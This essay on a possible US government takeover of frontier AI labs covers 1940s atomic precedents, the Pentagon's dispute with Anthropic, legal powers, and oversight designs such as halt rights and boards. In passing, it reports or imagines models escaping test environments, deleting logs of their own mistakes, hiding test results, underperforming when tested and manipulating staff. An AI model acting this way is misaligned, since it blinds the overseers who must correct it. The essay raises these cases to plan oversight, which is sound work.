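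Finally, Belfield says experts shouldn't give up their power easily, because a sprint needs them to argue for it and to do the work. He thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That seems too long, given that Britain had a plan for a bomb by mid-1941 and the United States was at war by the end of that year. Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. He also acknowledges that people have underestimated rivals, as when the Americans estimated that the Soviets would need ten years to build a bomb. So the lesson is to look for evidence about a rival, and to look again after the project starts, when people's careers and budgets depend on the old answer.

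### How well the comparison fits

In 1945 Congress could hardly write a sensible law on atomic energy without help from the few people who understood it. Far more people understand AI, but only a small number know how to train the most capable models, and a state project would need many of them. This gives those researchers bargaining power, but it may not last. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right and AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, the government will soon have much less to fear from researchers who threaten to leave.

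AI researchers can also argue in public about a state project before it exists, whereas Szilard could only petition in secret when the bomb was ready. If they wait until they are inside a classified project, an official like General Groves may decide which of their warnings reach the president.

But AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Everyone in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb could do, so the scientists only had to explain the implications. AI safety advocates today have to persuade people that the danger exists. Millions of people use AI products, but that doesn't make a loss of control easier to imagine. The incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company is useful evidence, but nobody died in it.

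The May–Johnson bill was also an unusually good target. It had a name, two sponsors and a hearing that was obviously too short, and it couldn't become law without votes in Congress. The government gained its influence over AI labs in 2026 largely through executive orders, an export-control letter and private requests, none of which needed a hearing or a vote that advocates could try to influence. If a president asks Congress to pay for a state AGI project, the methods of 1945 will be much more useful, particularly if advocates have an alternative bill and allies outside the field ready. They should also expect a spy scandal like the one that nearly defeated McMahon's bill.

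The physicists had another advantage, because many of them wanted to return to universities and had no employer with billions of dollars at stake. When staff at a frontier lab oppose a government takeover, officials can easily dismiss them as speaking for the lab's shareholders. Academics and independent safety organisations would be more credible on that question, though they know less about the newest models.

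The 1946 victory may also be a poor guide to what AI safety advocates could win. Congress got nearly everything it wanted under civilian control, including bombs, secrecy and a government monopoly. Advocates who propose an independent board with the power to stop training runs would be asking the state to give up some of its lead, which is closer to what Franck's committee asked for in June 1945.

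## Does planning for nationalization make it more likely?

The atomic scientists' campaign suggests that safety advocates should have proposals ready before the government acts. But a good plan for a state AGI project might make one more likely, so advocates who think a project would be a mistake could do harm by preparing for it.

### How a plan could cause a project

A published plan for nationalization might give officials the idea. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says that most of his friends in San Francisco had never considered a government project, but that most found it obvious once they did. Officials might react the same way.

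Plans can also make nationalization respectable, because each new proposal can cite earlier ones. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation as part of "growing calls for deeper government involvement", then discusses who should own and fund a project. By 2025 an official who liked the idea could cite a congressional panel, a consultancy and an essay by a former OpenAI employee.

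A detailed design also saves officials work, and they can choose which parts to use. An official could follow the legal route to a single project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes and set up the proposed geopolitics division to track rivals' progress, but leave out the board that could block training runs.

Finally, people tend to stop opposing things they think are certain. The advocate described earlier would rather have no project, but should lobby for an early one if they think a project is more likely than not. Enough confident forecasts could push their estimate above one half and turn them from an opponent of the project into a supporter.

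In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman (2024), who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, calls Aschenbrenner's forecast "performative" and accuses him of causing what he claims to predict. Futerman relies on securitisation theory, which holds that something becomes a security issue when people with authority call it a threat to survival and their audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. For example, a country might well bomb a neighbour's missile site that had killed five of its people, but nobody expects it to bomb a neighbour's coal plant that kills ten of them a year. Futerman thinks a state project is unlikely unless officials come to see AI as that kind of threat, and that Aschenbrenner is trying to persuade them that it is. He counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay series and six of "humanity".

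*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (Leicht, 2025) points out that many people gain from predicting state control. Defence contracts and high security would make established labs harder for a startup to displace. Defence companies want investors to expect government money. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who won't regulate a commercial product would accept rules for a strategic one. Even if nobody lies, other organisations then rewrite their proposals to suit the future they have heard about, and the debate moves from whether the state should take control to how it should do so.

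These arguments explain how forecasts could matter, but not how much they have mattered. The U.S.-China Commission made its recommendation five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, but the timing is only weak evidence that the essays led to it. No project has followed the recommendation.

### Is a state project inevitable?

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought agree that if centralization were inevitable, it would make sense to push for a good version early. But they don't think it is inevitable, and they answer three arguments that it is.

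One argument is that training will become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Forethought replies that rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to build and total revenue is $250 billion. Two companies that split the revenue equally would each make a $25 billion profit, so the second has a reason to enter. Competition may also produce enough new ideas to justify the duplicated costs, and antitrust law discourages monopolies. The profit example is a little generous, since competing companies would probably cut their prices and the leader might take much more than half of the revenue.

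Another argument is that the first lab to automate AI research will improve its systems so fast that nobody can catch up. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. They could supervise how the leading lab uses its models and make it sell cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. These policies might well keep several labs in the race, but they would need a government able to overrule the most powerful company in the world. Selling the weights would also give spies more places to steal them from.

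The last argument is that governments won't leave AGI to private companies because it is so important to national security. Forethought agrees that the US government will want to be heavily involved, but says it could do this through defence contracts or public-private partnerships. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* likewise argues that most military technologies didn't come from anything like the Manhattan Project. It discusses which difficult step the United States could stop China from copying. The software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks is a poor candidate, because a few engineers at a startup built a good version in a few months. Advanced chips seem a better candidate, but the government can restrict chip exports without merging any labs.

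Leicht's views have changed. In March 2025 he thought state control was far from certain, because private investors were already paying for AI and few politicians wanted an expensive takeover. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private data centre plan, he talked mostly about civilian uses, although a military pitch would have been easy. By summer 2026, Leicht had concluded in *Locked Down* that a government clampdown "will happen".

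Leicht attributes the change mainly to alarming incidents and the officials who reacted to them, which counts against seeing it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for instance, got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. Leicht also expects companies to have to ask the government before they release a model, host it or send its weights abroad. That amounts to soft nationalization, which could still leave several competing labs.

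### Do warnings about AI invite a takeover?

In June 2026, just after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, former White House AI czar David Sacks blamed the labs for their own trouble. He wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He still opposed nationalization because he thought a "Central Government AI" could censor and spy on Americans.

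Sacks complained about executives' warnings of job losses, although Ma describes him as blaming them for hyping AI's "enormous risks". In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, he says the executives "told us repeatedly that they will cause massive job loss", which he doesn't believe. His complaint is therefore a poor argument for keeping quiet about catastrophes. Sacks also doubted that keeping quiet would help by then, because he thought Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had already lost the public's trust, even though they had begun to withdraw their forecasts about jobs.

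Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, written for Stratechery in March 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, makes an argument that applies more directly to safety advocates. Thompson starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and says no government would let a private company with something that powerful dictate terms to its military. He thinks Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. An article in The Cairo Review argues that a lab that withholds a model as too dangerous has "conceded the central premise behind state control". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* links recent calls for nationalization to Anthropic's warning about Mythos.

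Such warnings probably make state control somewhat more likely, but so do the dangers themselves. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* describes the dispute as "not just an issue of messaging" but one of who has ultimate power. If Anthropic had released Mythos without a warning, officials might have learned what it could do from a wave of break-ins, and a takeover might have looked more reasonable than it did after the warning. Advocates can do more by choosing what they ask for than by withholding warnings. For example, a warning that comes with a draft law on testing gives worried officials an alternative to seizing the labs.

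### When planning is worth the risk

Let *p* be the chance of a state project if nobody plans for one, and *d* the amount that planning adds to this chance. Let *h* be the harm an unprepared project would do compared with no project, and *g* the amount by which planning reduces that harm. The expected harm is *p* × *h* without planning and (*p* + *d*) × (*h* − *g*) with it, so planning pays if:

(*p* + *d*) × *g* > *d* × *h*

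The left side is the value of having a better project if one happens, and the right side is the harm from making a project more likely.

With illustrative values of *p* = 0.3, *g* = 2 and *h* = 10, planning that adds five percentage points to the chance of a project has a benefit of 0.70 and a harm of 0.50, so it is worth doing. If it adds ten points, the benefit is 0.80 but the harm is 1.00, so it is not. The break-even value of *d* is *pg* / (*h* − *g*), or 7.5 points in this example.

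Planning is easier to justify when a project is likely anyway. If *p* is 0.6, the break-even point rises to 15 percentage points. Above 0.8, planning is worthwhile even if it makes the project certain, because it can add so little probability. The argument from inevitability is sound to this extent, but only for people whose estimate of *p* is right.

The value of *g* has to account for the chance that officials ignore the plan. If a set of safety rules would reduce the harm by 5, *g* is 2 when the government has a 40% chance of adopting them, but only 1 when the chance is 20%. That drop in *g* lowers the break-even point from 7.5 points to about 3.3. Advocates who have never spoken to the officials concerned should probably assume a low *g*, however good their rules are.

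Someone who thinks a state project would be far worse than no project should be more cautious about planning for one. If *h* is 50 and the other numbers stay the same, planning is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1.25 points to the likelihood of nationalization. But a project that bad may also leave more room for improvement, in which case *g* would be higher too. Anyone who thinks a state project would be better than none faces no dilemma, because they would see making one more likely as a benefit.

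### Public, private and dual-purpose plans

Advocates could publish a plan, show it only to a few trusted people, or do dual-purpose work that would be useful whether or not a project happens. The table compares these options using the same *p* and *h* as before. The other numbers are also invented, based on the assumption that a private plan is less likely than a published one to encourage a project, but also less useful if one happens.

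| Kind of planning | Added chance (*d*) | Improvement (*g*) | Benefit if no project happens | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Private | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Dual-purpose | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Private planning is less useful partly because fewer people can find its mistakes. A constitutional lawyer might spot that a proposed board would be unlawful, or a security engineer might know that a rule couldn't work in a real data centre. Leicht worries that a secretive government could dismiss outside experts for not knowing the classified facts. People who plan in secret could easily treat their own critics the same way.

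Secrecy would also make a plan less legitimate. People who say they fear concentrated power would be deciding in private who should control AGI. If the plan leaked, opponents could say that the safety movement had been secretly preparing a government takeover, and people who share Sacks's fears would readily believe it.

If enough people read the plan to make it good, it is quite likely to leak. If each of 30 readers independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. A leaked plan might encourage a project as much as a published plan would, while still containing the mistakes that public criticism would have removed. With *d* at 0.05 and *g* at 1, the leaked plan's net value would be −0.15, so it would have been better not to write it.

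Advocates could instead publish the safety rules and leave out instructions for taking over the labs. A board that can stop training runs makes a project safer and less attractive to an official in a hurry, while a legal route to a takeover only makes the takeover easier. In *Locked Down*, Leicht declines to describe the most aggressive forms of state control because he doesn't want to help make them real. But he also says anyone could work them out in an afternoon with a language model, the export-control rules and the Defense Production Act, and he is sure someone in the Biden administration did. Leaving out the instructions therefore won't delay a determined official for long, though advocates lose almost nothing by doing it.

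A disclaimer probably achieves even less. *Soft Nationalization* states that it is "not advocating" a national security approach and only describes how the government is likely to behave, but officials can use the description and ignore the disclaimer.

Dual-purpose work does best in the table because a project probably won't happen, and only this kind of planning has any value if it doesn't. Forethought recommends research on information security as well as ways to prevent secret loyalties. Leicht suggests better protection for whistleblowers and a body that investigates AI accidents. He also wants independent testing organisations that are better than the NSA at evaluating models, so that officials would find it harder to argue that only the intelligence agencies can do the job. If that worked, *d* would be negative, and the planning would make a takeover less likely as well as less dangerous.

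Dual-purpose work can still help people who want a government takeover. Labs with government-standard security would be easier to merge, and a government that no longer feared theft might be more willing to race. Dual-purpose work also leaves gaps, since advocates can't prepare rules for who would command a merged project without imagining one.

### How much can planning still add?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that almost no one had worked out how a government project should operate. A detailed plan might have had a large effect then. By 2026, politicians and executives were discussing public ownership without help from safety advocates. Trump was talking about a "partnership" with the labs, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, predicted full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

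The heads of the labs have also raised the idea. Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Ma cites a report that Altman suggested government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025. The Cato Institute (2026) thinks the administration's stakes in other companies helped set the precedent for Sanders's proposal. With these people already promoting or practicing government ownership, safety advocates could hardly make it much more thinkable.

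But most of these proposals are about who should share in the profits. A government could own half of every lab and leave them all competing, and a senator who wants dividends for the public may not support merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Advocates could therefore still have some influence on whether the government considers a single project, though less than in 2024, because at least two detailed designs are already public. Another paper on safety rules might raise the chance of a project by a percentage point or two, well below the break-even point in the first example. A step-by-step guide to merging the labs could raise it more and would do less to make the project safe.

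Any plan would probably have the most effect just after a disaster, when officials had only days to respond and little time to write their own. They might take over the labs because someone had shown them how, or they might already have decided to and need safety rules that same week.

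## How can advocates prepare for a sudden government takeover?

A president who suddenly decided to take control of a frontier lab would rely on existing laws and on whichever people and documents were readily available. Advocates can prepare by learning what those laws allow and trying to be among those people.

### What could set off a takeover

The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten control in stages and to consider seizing a lab only if lighter measures fail or a crisis hits. It lists four possible triggers: a shock from China, a training run that officials discover too late, a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold (such as greatly lowering the barriers to biological engineering), and military dependence on frontier models so heavy that the armed forces demand guaranteed access.

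The event that triggered a takeover would affect what officials did first. If spies had stolen a model's weights, officials would probably lock down the data centres and start vetting staff. After an accident with an uncontrolled model, they might want to switch everything off, whereas in a war they would want the models running under military direction. Advocates who prepare only for a government that wants to race could have nothing useful to propose to one that wants to stop.

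The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 show how little procedure a sudden takeover might involve. Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about a possible way around the model's safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House then improvised a decision together. Advocates who know people only at the labs and in Congress would have missed most of those discussions.

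### The legal powers

No American law sets out how to take over an AI lab, so a president would have to combine powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

| Power | What it permits | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Making firms accept and prioritise defence contracts, directing scarce supplies, and collecting information about an industry | Whether it can force a lab to change its model, or reserve most advanced chips for one project |
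| Supply-chain designation | Excluding a supplier from sensitive government systems | Whether a supplier that openly limits how customers use its product counts as a risk |
| Classification | Keeping secret any information the government owns, produces or controls | Whether it covers research that a lab paid for itself |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners in the US | Whether restrictions on code violate free speech |
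| Emergency economic powers | Blocking dealings that involve foreign interests, once the president declares an emergency | How far they reach into an American company's business at home |

Export controls could disrupt a lab within hours. Labs employ many foreign researchers, and an order barring them from seeing controlled technology could stop most of a team from working.

The best-known precedent against outright seizure is from 1952, when President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. The ruling came eight weeks after the seizure, which was fast, and the owners got their mills back. An AI lab's owners would have less to gain from a similar victory, because by then the government could have copied the model weights.

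The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, cite the law professor Ilya Somin's view that forcing AI companies to hand over half their stock would probably break this rule. They doubt that a "voluntary" deal would be much better, since the government can affect a company's contracts, energy supply and antitrust problems while negotiating.

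### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The nearest thing to a test of these powers began as a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

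In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. The limits on these uses existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

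On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out the contradiction in threatening to treat the company as both a danger and indispensable.

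Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day on the basis of a social media post. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

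The government didn't act as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here." In April the NSA and NASA began using Mythos. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by June agencies were pressing for the model and the White House had given them no clear guidance.

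Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a hearing. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also held that the law didn't allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

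On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority thought Anthropic did this, however good its intentions, by training its preferences into each new version of Claude. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to obey or risk the same label.

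The different laws explain much of the conflict between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The California judge thought the Pentagon was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was reacting to a refused contract term. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

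On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime. In September, officials expected to move all the Pentagon's classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

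### How long a lab can hold out

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they stopped constraining the Pentagon once it stopped using Claude. A lab's conditions protect the public only while the government can't get a similar model elsewhere, or if every lab insists on the same ones. OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that labs won't do this unless a law requires it. Mythos gave Anthropic more leverage because agencies wanted a model they couldn't easily replace.

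Courts were slow to help. Six months passed between Hegseth's announcement and the California judgment. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, saying it wouldn't lightly override the military during an active conflict. It later held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic before hearing its side because it needed to act quickly. A lab or an advocate challenging a wartime takeover will probably have to argue about it after it has happened.

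Within eight days of Anthropic's lawsuit, groups filing briefs on the company's side included former military service secretaries, civil liberties lawyers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and staff of OpenAI and Google. The docket lists only one brief for the government, from Thayer. After Anthropic lost, 17 former officials from both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Such a broad coalition would be useful in a takeover, though it didn't persuade the D.C. Circuit's majority.

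The dispute is still a poor guide to a takeover. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions, but didn't try to seize the weights, direct Anthropic's research or replace its managers. When the company refused, the government cut ties with it. A takeover would instead put the lab under government control, and its managers couldn't respond by declining a contract. Hegseth also never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts in this case had no reason to decide whether the Act could force a lab to supply a model on the government's terms.

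### What to prepare

The times below are rough estimates for a small, competent group that starts from nothing.

| Preparation | Who would do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft bill and executive order | Lawyers at policy organisations, with congressional staff | 3 months |
| Safety staff with security clearances | Researchers, sponsored by agencies or contractors | 1 year or more |
| Trusted contacts in agencies and Congress | Policy staff at safety organisations | 1–2 years |
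| Protected reporting channels | Labs for internal channels, Congress for legal protection | 1 month; 1 year or more |
| Continued access for outside evaluators | Evaluation groups, labs and the Commerce Department | 6 months, or 18 with a facility clearance |
| Handover records of model faults | Safety teams at the labs | 1 month, then an update for each model |

The preparations that take longest need to start first. Anthropic's vetting for a top-secret facility clearance, for example, took 18 months. If a takeover has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is about a 15% chance that it happens within that time.

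**Draft legislation and orders.** Senator McMahon introduced his atomic energy bill eleven weeks after the May–Johnson bill. A takeover by executive order might leave advocates only hours, so they need a single page that an official could paste into the order and a full bill for Congress to consider later. The page might keep the safety team in place and preserve outside testing. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh is wary of laws that would let the government pool the country's computing power, because they could make racing more attractive and an agreement with China less likely. Advocates who share that worry have another reason to leave takeover powers out of their drafts.

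**Cleared staff.** Researchers need an agency or contractor to sponsor them for a security clearance. Marsh suggests creating a reserve of AI experts under a little-used part of the Defense Production Act. If the government used the Act to help take over a lab, these experts could then work on making the lab safer. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which may keep paying most of their salaries. Marsh admits that more expertise could help a president gain unchecked control of the industry, but considers this a minor risk, partly because much of the danger comes from lab leaders acting in secret. That reason is weaker after a takeover, because the lab's leaders would then answer to the president.

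**Trusted contacts.** Marsh also proposes a joint congressional committee that would study AGI for two years, with its own staff and the power to demand confidential information from labs. Until one exists, advocates need to know individual members of Congress, career officials at the Commerce and Energy Departments, and security staff at the cloud companies. Some of these contacts should have no links to a frontier lab. When Hegseth denounced Anthropic, he also attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement many safety advocates have ties to. Former military officers might still get a meeting when those advocates couldn't.

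**Reporting channels.** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel through which technical staff could raise safety concerns anonymously. A representative would argue on their behalf, and managers would have to resolve the matter. For emergencies, the model is CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A lab could set up its internal channel within weeks, but staff would need new legal protection to use it confidently once their work became secret.

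The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models by agreement with the labs. Independent evaluators could ask for contracts that stay in force if control of a lab changes hands. A government could still cancel these contracts, but it would have to decide to, whereas without them evaluators might lose access just because someone disabled their accounts. Evaluators with security-cleared staff and premises would be harder to exclude on grounds of secrecy.

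Each lab should keep a short, current record of its models' known problems, ready for a handover. It would list failed tests, known ways around the safeguards, training runs that staff stopped and why, and the people who understand each problem. Without it, a new director's staff could spend weeks rediscovering faults, particularly if export rules or failed background checks had barred the relevant researchers from the work. The record would be valuable to spies, so the lab should guard it almost as carefully as the model weights.

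Published work covers parts of this list. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a government project already exists and includes response plans for stolen weights and attempted power grabs. Marsh covers the two or three years before that. *America's Superintelligence Project* discusses how a national project might work. None of these focuses mainly on the days when control changes hands. Agencies and labs may have private plans for those days, but outsiders can't check or rely on them.

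### A hypothetical first week

In this hypothetical scenario, the president learns on a Monday in 2028 that foreign hackers have copied the weights of a lab's best model. An order that evening puts the lab's data centres under a director from the Department of Energy. The lab is training a more capable successor, and two weeks earlier its safety team found that the unfinished model sometimes deletes the logs of its own mistakes.

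| Day | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Lawyers write the order in four hours. It covers security and says nothing about safety. | An official who knows the draft adds a paragraph keeping the safety team and outside evaluators in place. |
| Tuesday | Guards send home everyone without a clearance, including most of the safety team. | Four cleared safety researchers stay, and the others continue on less sensitive work. |
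| Wednesday | The director asks whether training can continue. The remaining engineers know of no reason to stop. | The director's staff read the handover record and learn about the deleted logs. |
| Thursday | A researcher at home wants to warn someone but fears prosecution. | The researcher uses the dissent channel, and the warning reaches the director and the White House within an hour. |
| Friday | Training resumes with more chips. | Evaluators reproduce the fault, and the director delays the run. |
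| Weekend | Members of Congress learn about the takeover from the news. | Two members who already understand the problem ask for a closed briefing. |

In the unprepared version, the director makes a bad decision because the people who know about the fault are at home, even though nobody wants to train a dangerous model. The handover record is the easiest way to prevent that, since it takes a month to write and requires no help from the government. The cleared researchers matter almost as much, because a director under pressure may not understand what deleted logs imply unless someone in the building can explain.

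The prepared version also depends on the director being willing to listen. Another director might read the same record, decide that the thieves are about to overtake the United States, and resume training on Wednesday afternoon. The members of Congress could still ask about the written warning at their briefing, but the model would already be training.

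## What safety provisions would advocates demand?

The most detailed published design for a state AGI project is Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 paper, which proposes seven features that advocates who want to shape such a project could ask for. The paper is neutral on whether to centralize.

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Compulsory reports on dangerous capabilities, emergency alerts and a channel for dissent |
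| Pause protocols | Agreed danger thresholds, and a right for technical staff to halt training |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to refuse permission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals' progress, and plans for crises such as a threat of war |
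| Verification project | Technology for checking that countries keep to an agreement limiting AI |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research |

The reports, the right to halt and the board could stop the project. The other features mostly give its leaders better information or more options. The team that estimates risk would be separate from the people who manage it, because someone who wants to go ahead may be tempted to lower the estimate. The geopolitics division would be separate from the AI developers, who could exaggerate China's progress to justify hurrying. The verification project could sit outside the secret core, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratory, so that foreign scientists could help. Automated research would be limited because people have to check the results. If AI made research 30 times faster, reviewing it might take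 30 times as many human hours.

### Reporting a danger in time

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every three months, each time the project increased its effective compute by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The choice of factor would greatly affect the number of reports. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, reporting at those thresholds would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

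Advocates would demand that a capability be reported well before it became dangerous enough to justify stopping training, so that leaders had time to react. The list would specify each capability and how to test for it, which the companies' own frameworks often fail to do. But a model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks clear evidence that nobody can develop reliable tests in time should itself trigger a pause.

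The proposed emergency alerts would copy CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. Staff in the field labelled any message that met the criteria, and labelled messages went to all the main intelligence agencies at once. *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified article by Tidwell, dates the system's start to July 1958, a year earlier than Hastings-Woodhouse does. Most of the gain in speed came within months, when the average delay fell to about an hour and a half.

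Some of CRITIC's early problems would probably recur in an AGI project. One message addressed to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff got him out of bed, and nobody else could have it until he released it. Some officials expected every alert to be momentous, but many alerts mattered only as part of a pattern visible in Washington. Similarly, an engineer who sees a model probe a network may not know that another team has just caught the same model hiding test results. Tidwell's figures measure only how fast messages travelled, not whether presidents made better decisions.

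Non-emergency concerns would go through the anonymous dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case, and the complainant can appeal. Legal protection for people who use the channel is less certain. Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. The paper suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

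### How an engineer could stop a training run

Suppose an engineer is watching the project's largest training run at 2 a.m. A routine test shows that the model has found a flaw in the software that confines it and copied a file to a computer it shouldn't be able to reach.

The engineer can halt the run with one call to a designated colleague, and doesn't need a manager's approval or anyone else's help. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. By 2:10 the run has stopped. Breaking out of confinement is on the list of reportable capabilities, so an alert goes to the president, the board and the two monitoring teams at the same time.

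The engineer has to send the monitoring teams a report justifying the halt by about 3 a.m. If the teams find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Each extension of the halt needs approval from someone more senior, and if nobody at a lower level resolves the problem, the board decides whether training resumes.

Around midday a manager proposes fixing the flaw and training the model not to repeat the behaviour. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against such hasty patches because they can teach a model to hide its bad behaviour. To restart the run, the technical team has to give the board a safety case, including a plan for what to do if the model turns out to be dangerous. Restarting needs a supermajority, so a narrow vote in favour would leave the run halted. If the board approves and the engineer still disagrees,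 the engineer can use the dissent channel.

The obvious worry is false alarms. If 200 people can halt a run and each does so by mistake once in a hundred months, there will be about two false alarms a month. Halts of an hour each would take up 0.3% of the training time, but halts of a week each would take up almost half. So the right to halt is practical only if senior staff can quickly end a mistaken halt. A saboteur could also abuse the right, and Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not order one. The paper leans towards immediate halts because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within minutes.

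Other industries already do something like this. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and after several fatal accidents in the 1970s airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains. But Toyota's managers want to hear about faults, while the director of an AGI project who has promised to beat China may not. Staff who have seen a colleague suffer for halting a run will hesitate to do it themselves.

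### The board and its four checkpoints

The board would also vote at set points in each model's development, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm:

- before pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data
- after pre-training, before the further training that improves its skills and shapes its behaviour
- before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up research
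- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Each time, the technical team would present a safety case and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions such as adopting a new test. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the supermajority should be, but a two-thirds threshold would require four votes on a board of five.

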